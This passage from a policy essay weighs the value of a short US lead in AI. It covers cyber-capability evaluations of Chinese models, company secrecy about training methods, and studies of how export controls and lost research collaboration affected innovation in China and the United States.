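Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. But ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from less than 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. The difference in average steps and Kimi K3's complete failure to reach the last stage of ExploitBench are better evidence of a gap.

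The comparison has other limits. The evaluators switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary customers would have found those models less useful for hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than the others because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

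The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly. This is plausible, because American companies block many hacking requests, which would leave a rival fewer good answers to copy. If so, safeguards against misuse may also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills. But Anthropic predicted in a letter to lawmakers that distillation would help Chinese companies match the cyber abilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner.

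A model well behind the leaders can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A short lead makes individual licences less useful. Suppose an American laboratory had applied in early February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was new, to share controlled technology behind the model with a foreign partner. More than half the companies that answered a survey question about licensing times reported average waits of over 180 days, so approval might have come in August. But by June, according to CAISI, GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6's cyber abilities, and anyone could download it. From then on, the delay would have hurt the partnership while protecting little of Opus 4.6's advantage in cyber abilities.

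In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against abandoning safety rules to win a race with China, because AI advances spread quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and he thinks a temporary lead is not worth a permanent loss of safety. Although he is not writing about export controls, his argument applies to any policy that makes lasting sacrifices for a few months' advantage. It assumes that a rival will soon catch up whatever the leader does, and that little of importance happens in the meantime.

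The opposite argument is that a month's lead matters more when progress is fast. Before September 2024 the frontier advanced by about six points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a six-month lead equalled about three points. At the current speed it equals seven. The lag may also help defenders. AISI describes it as a period in which organisations with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed. Kimi K3's results suggest that open models had not matched them by July.

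This argument holds only if defenders have access to the leading models and use the time, and if a control makes the lead longer. If AI systems increasingly help develop their successors, an early advantage could grow, but the follower will also have AI systems to help it and can copy some of the leader's results.

Abiri is right that a particular model soon loses its advantage, but the overall American lead has lasted much longer because American companies keep releasing better models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. Standing controls that still matter for each new generation, such as those on chips, therefore suit this fast-moving lead better than slow decisions about each model or method. Short restrictions also suit it if officials know what they want defenders to do before the restrictions end.

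### Do laboratories guard their methods better than the law does?

Company secrecy now does more than export law to limit the spread of training methods, because the law doesn't list most of them. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Many estimates put the American lead in AI at about the same length.

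American laboratories still publish a good deal of research, especially on safety, but they reveal much less about how they train their best models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed some of the questions. Epoch AI labels its estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-5 "speculative" in its database, but it is confident about the figure for DeepSeek's V3, whose developers published the details.

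Secrecy can protect a method from the day someone invents it, whereas export controls can't cover it until officials learn that it exists and describe it in a rule. Secrecy also applies to domestic competitors, through whom a method might otherwise reach foreign ones. But California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so know-how often moves between American laboratories. Secrecy about training also does little to prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to its model has to show customers the model's answers.

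A company decides what to keep secret according to its own interests, which may change. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its largest Llama model, with a long paper on how it trained the model. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, though no export rule required either decision.

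## Do limits on knowledge flows slow rivals more than the country that imposes them?

Companies keep methods secret, and governments control exports, partly to stay ahead. The best way to test whether this works is to compare people or companies that lost access to knowledge with similar ones that did not. Most studies that make this comparison find losses on both sides. China seems to lose more in total when American and Chinese scientists stop working together, but some Chinese companies have invented more after losing access to American goods. Hardly anyone has measured the effect on lead time.

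### Secret patents in the Second World War

The closest test of withholding new inventions comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications, or about one in 25, to be kept secret. The applications covered technologies such as radar, encryption devices and synthetic rubber. The inventors could not disclose their work or file for a patent abroad without permission. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders at once.

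In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used that mass release to separate the effects of long and short secrecy. An invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and filing year, and counted how often later patents cited them. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret.

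Long secrecy reduced the number of later inventions that built on the secret ones. Among companies outside the wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the difference between open patents from those years. The gap came mostly from inventions three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed progress rather than ended it.

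Gross found no such loss for companies inside the programme, which could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers. This suggests that secrecy does less harm if the people who can improve an invention are allowed to see it.

Secrecy also changed the direction of research. Companies that had received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies without government contracts. Gross thinks they probably did less research, rather than continuing to invent without applying for patents, because large companies would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

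The orders kept the inventions out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in books or other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. But Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union could have learned about an invention from spies or developed it themselves, and word counts cannot show whether they did. The study therefore gives good evidence of how much secrecy harmed the United States, but very little evidence of how much it slowed other countries.

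### When Chinese and American scientists stopped working together

In 2018 the Justice Department's China Initiative and investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made it riskier for American scientists to work with Chinese colleagues. Neither was an export control, and most joint research stayed legal, but they show what happens when people stop creating knowledge together.

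Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation*, compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. From 2018 to 2021, the number of papers by the first group fell only about 1 per cent relative to the second. Citations fell by 6 per cent, and papers in the most cited journals by 9 per cent.

The Chinese researchers found new co-authors, but these had weaker publication records than the Americans they replaced. The most cited third of researchers lost about 13 per cent of their citations. Those who had usually worked under a senior American author lost 23 per cent of their papers in top journals, while those whose American colleagues had played supporting roles lost almost nothing.

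Aghion and colleagues estimate that China lost about a fifth of the top-journal papers it would otherwise have published, or about 12,000 in 2021. This assumes that everyone who lost an American co-author suffered as much as the researchers in the sample, whose own losses came to only about 1 per cent of China's top-journal papers. Li and Wang, in a similar study that Aghion and colleagues discuss, found a considerably smaller effect. Chinese science kept growing quickly despite the losses.

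American scientists' output also suffered. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group published about 2 per cent fewer medical and biological papers, and citations to those papers fell by 10 per cent. The fall in citations does not prove that the group's research got worse, because other scientists may have become reluctant to cite it.

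Some of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had depended on laboratories and equipment in China. Two thought they had done their best research with Chinese colleagues.

The average affected researcher lost about as much in China as in the United States, though the American study covered only life sciences. But China had more researchers at risk, with 146,000 who had American co-authors in 2018, compared with 99,000 in the United States who had Chinese co-authors. Aghion and colleagues calculate that 50 per cent more research was exposed to the break in China. If exposed research suffered equally in both countries, China lost about three papers for every two that the United States lost.

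Limiting knowledge flows to gain a relative advantage would sacrifice much of the leading country's own innovation. Its lead would grow only if the transfer of knowledge to rivals fell by a larger proportion than its own innovation, and neither study measures transfer.

Working with foreign scientists seems to matter more than reading their papers. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese scientists began citing American research less. But according to Aghion and colleagues, the same study found that Chinese scientists who drew on American papers remained about as productive as those who drew on British ones. Similarly, Collins found that laboratories trying to build a laser needed contact with people who had already built one.

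### Fewer students and different subjects

Some effects will take longer to appear. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. If a student stayed in China in 2019, an American laboratory lost nothing that year, but the student might have been one of its best engineers in 2026. Papers published up to 2021 cannot show that loss.

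American scientists also changed what they studied. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 who had worked with other foreigners. After 2018 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding and moved further from their usual subjects. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Part of the fall in funding may be due to scientists applying for fewer grants.

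Changing subject helped scientists recover funding in less sensitive fields, but not in fields such as nanotechnology and electronics. Li and colleagues mention Gang Chen, an MIT professor who moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. Prosecutors had charged him under the China Initiative and later dropped the case. If a scientist made such a move and published as much as before, a count of papers would show little change, even though the United States had lost a semiconductor researcher.

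### Joint research in AI

Most evidence on AI is descriptive and has no comparison group. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) examines almost 500,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. American researchers worked with Chinese colleagues on a growing share of their papers, while the American share of China's partnerships fell slightly after 2017. Both can happen if China's total output is growing fast. For example, if joint papers rise from 100 to 120 while China's total rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the joint share of Chinese papers falls from 10 to 8 per cent, even though the two countries are working together more.

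Later figures suggest a real decline in joint research between China and the United States. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries. Policy was probably not the only cause, because the pandemic stopped most travel during part of that period and companies were publishing less about their best models. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* finds that joint research on critical technologies peaked in 2019, and attributes much of the decline since then to American security policies. It also notes that the United States is still China's largest research partner.

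China has become less dependent on foreign partners as its own research has grown. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), China published about 604,000 scientific papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. Papers with foreign co-authors rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, but their share of the total fell from 23 to 18 per cent. Papers by Chinese authors alone are now cited about as often as the world average, though less often than those with foreign co-authors.

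Chinese researchers who lose American partners can also look elsewhere. Preliminary figures suggest that after the United States put several Chinese universities with close military ties on the Entity List, those universities worked less with Americans and more with other Chinese institutions and other countries. In AI, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that between 2000 and 2021 Japan's research ties grew faster with China than with the United States, while France's grew faster with the United States. American limits on joint research will therefore achieve less if allies do not adopt them.

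### Chinese companies that lost American goods or partners

Two careful studies of Chinese companies seem to contradict each other. One found that export controls increased patenting, and the other that they reduced it.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule on goods that might help China's armed forces. Officials drafted a list of 77 product categories, then removed 18. The paper compares Chinese importers of goods in the 59 restricted categories with importers of goods in the 18 removed categories, in a sample of about 10,000 companies.

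Importers of the restricted goods bought almost 90 per cent less of them from the United States and did not fully replace them from other countries. By 2013, they had increased research spending by 49 per cent and patent applications by 41 per cent relative to other importers. Patents rose in the fields the rule covered and also in unrelated ones.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before, but the increase came to only about one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers.

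Officials had removed the 18 categories partly because they mattered less to the military, so the Chinese government may have had its own reasons to support the other 59. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) examined 182 Chinese companies with ties to the Entity List and compared those added between 2013 and 2019 with similar unlisted companies. Listing reduced patent applications by about 10 per cent, or 14 per cent after adjusting for quality. These figures could overstate the loss in innovation, because listed companies may have patented less partly to avoid revealing their work.

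The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without American partners applied for more patents after they were listed. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A company that can no longer buy a part has a reason to invent a replacement, but losing a research partner reduces its ability to invent.

Cao and colleagues found that when the government listed companies in a technology field, American companies in that field that had worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents, though there was no significant change among American companies in the field as a whole.

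Other studies disagree about the effects of the Entity List. Zhang et al. (2025) found that being placed on the list increased patent applications by publicly traded Chinese companies between 2017 and 2022. But applications can rise without any improvement in technology, and Chinese governments have often paid companies to file patents.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) comes closer to measuring transfer. American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in fields under American restrictions, relative to other fields. But Chinese engineers can read an American patent even if its owner never files it in China, so the fall may show that American companies expected to sell less there rather than that China learned less.

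### Does higher research spending mean that a control has failed?

Extra research spending by a Chinese company can be a sign of resilience or a burden imposed by an export control. If the company spends $50 million to reinvent a part it used to buy for $5 million, it has less money for other projects. But if the new part works, the company no longer needs the American supplier. The control may then have slowed the company for five years and made it harder to restrain afterwards.

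After the 2007 rule, the affected importers' sales fell by about 3 per cent relative to the comparison group, but they also filed more patents. Both interpretations therefore seem partly right.

Many studies measure research intensity, which is research spending divided by sales and can rise just because sales fall. Huawei, which the United States added to its Entity List in May 2019, spent 15.3 per cent of its revenue on research that year and 22.4 per cent in 2021. Its actual research spending rose only about 8 per cent over that period. The share rose by almost half mostly because revenue fell by a quarter, largely as a result of the damage the controls did to its phone business.

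The same caution applies to *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which found that listed manufacturers raised their research intensity by about 17 per cent in the following year. It attributed the increase partly to government subsidies, which are also a cost to China. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending or intensity in data from 2015 to 2022.

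Researchers would have to look at what the spending produced to tell whether it showed resilience or was a burden. In August 2023, about three years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. TSMC had first made phone chips of that generation for Huawei in 2018, so the company had recovered, but with technology that was five years old.

### What American companies lost

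Export controls can reduce American innovation if companies lose sales that would have paid for research. Abiri cites a 2024 study by Andreas Schumacher for CSIS that found no negative effect on innovation across thirty semiconductor companies. This is useful evidence against predictions of immediate damage, but thirty companies are too few to detect a small effect reliably, and the study appeared only two years after the broad chip controls of October 2022. Demand for AI chips was also growing so fast that Nvidia could lose Chinese customers and still increase its research budget.

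The loss may come later if Chinese customers switch suppliers for good. According to another CSIS paper that Abiri cites, Chinese companies are redesigning products to avoid American parts. A customer that fears future controls may do this even when current rules allow the sale.

Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Crosignani and others, which found that American suppliers' share prices, bank loans, profits and employment fell after the government restricted their Chinese customers. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock-market value. That figure reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure lost research, but companies with lower profits and less credit usually find research harder to pay for.

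### The satellite controls of 1999

Commercial satellites are the best-known warning about export controls. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after launch. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped review the accident, and a congressional committee later concluded that they had given China know-how that could improve its missiles. Congress responded by moving satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's much stricter weapons list in March 1999.

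The change affected sales to allies as well as to China. American engineers sometimes needed State Department approval to discuss a satellite's design with a European customer. European manufacturers began advertising satellites without American parts, and China launched one of these satellites in 2007.

The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to about 40 per cent in the mid-2000s, according to industry figures. Manufacturers blamed the controls. But the late 1990s were an unusual boom, when American companies built dozens of satellites for new phone networks such as Iridium. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, and orders collapsed when the telecommunications bubble burst. European manufacturers had also been merging and improving their products.

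A rough calculation suggests that the controls caused some of the fall in the American share, but not most of it. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls. World satellite manufacturing revenue was then around $10 billion a year, so a fall of 20 percentage points was worth about $2 billion a year. Even if all the lost sales were of satellites, they would account for less than a third of that amount. The companies had a reason to exaggerate their losses, but they also could not count foreign customers who never asked them for a price.

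The benefit to the United States is harder to identify. China's Long March rockets went almost thirteen years without a failed launch after late 1996, and the controls came too late to withhold whatever the American engineers had already explained. China also built and launched a communications satellite for Nigeria in 2007, though it failed in orbit the next year. A law of January 2013 allowed most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce list but kept the ban on sending them to China.

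### Do the results support early control?

The restrictions in these studies fell on knowledge of very different ages.

| Evidence | What the restriction affected | Effect on the rival | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | New inventions | Unknown | Delayed follow-on inventions; some companies left the field |
| Aghion and colleagues; Jia and colleagues | Current scientific research | Citations down 6% for affected researchers | Citations down 10% for affected life scientists |
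| Cao and colleagues | Goods, technology and research partnerships, both new and old | Patents down 10% at listed companies | Fewer patents from companies with Chinese partners |
| Liu and colleagues | Goods already on sale | More patents, lower sales | Not measured |
| Satellite controls | An established industry | Unclear | Lost sales, though the amount is disputed |

Restrictions on current research reduced the rival's output, while a restriction on goods already in trade increased its patenting. These results give some support to early control. They also support the warning that early control harms the leader's innovation more, because the clearest American research losses also came from restrictions on current research.

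The comparison is weak, however, because the cases differ in more than the age of the knowledge. The restrictions on research separated people who worked together, while the 2007 rule stopped sales of products. Losing a colleague may do more harm than losing a product, however old the technology is. None of the studies here examined the same restriction on both a young technology and a mature one.

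Cao and colleagues provide a hint that the rival's ability matters at least as much as the technology's age. Listing did less damage to Chinese companies that already had strong patent portfolios or worked in industries where China was close to the American level. A government that relied on this result would aim controls at fields where the rival was still far behind, whether or not the technology was new.

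None of these results translates directly into lead time. If a rival's progress slowed by the same 6 per cent as its researchers' citations, a five-year project would take about four months longer. But progress on a difficult machine may depend on one part or one experienced engineer. Losing either could delay the project for years with hardly any effect on the number of papers, while losing a hundred less important co-authors might not delay it at all.

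### How supporters of controls can reply

Supporters of controls can accept nearly all these findings without changing their position. They aim to keep particular capabilities from a rival's armed forces, and a rival can publish more papers and file more patents every year without obtaining those capabilities. China would also have spent heavily on its own chips without the controls. It announced its plan for self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing in 2015, before most of the recent controls, so later increases in research spending are not all a reaction to them.

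When an interviewer asked about Huawei's new phone in April 2024, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that the controls were working (quoted in Liu et al.). She was defending her own policy, and the gap alone does not show how large it would have been without controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had no such reason to defend the controls when he said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

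This reply is much stronger for chips and chipmaking equipment than for joint research. A company that lacks chips cannot train as large a model this year, however many engineers it has. A Chinese scientist who loses an American co-author usually finds another colleague, and the American has to find a replacement too. Supporters of limits on joint research therefore need separate evidence that the American partner was giving away more knowledge than she received. The studies of co-authors do not provide it, because they count each side's later publications and do not measure what each had learned from the other.
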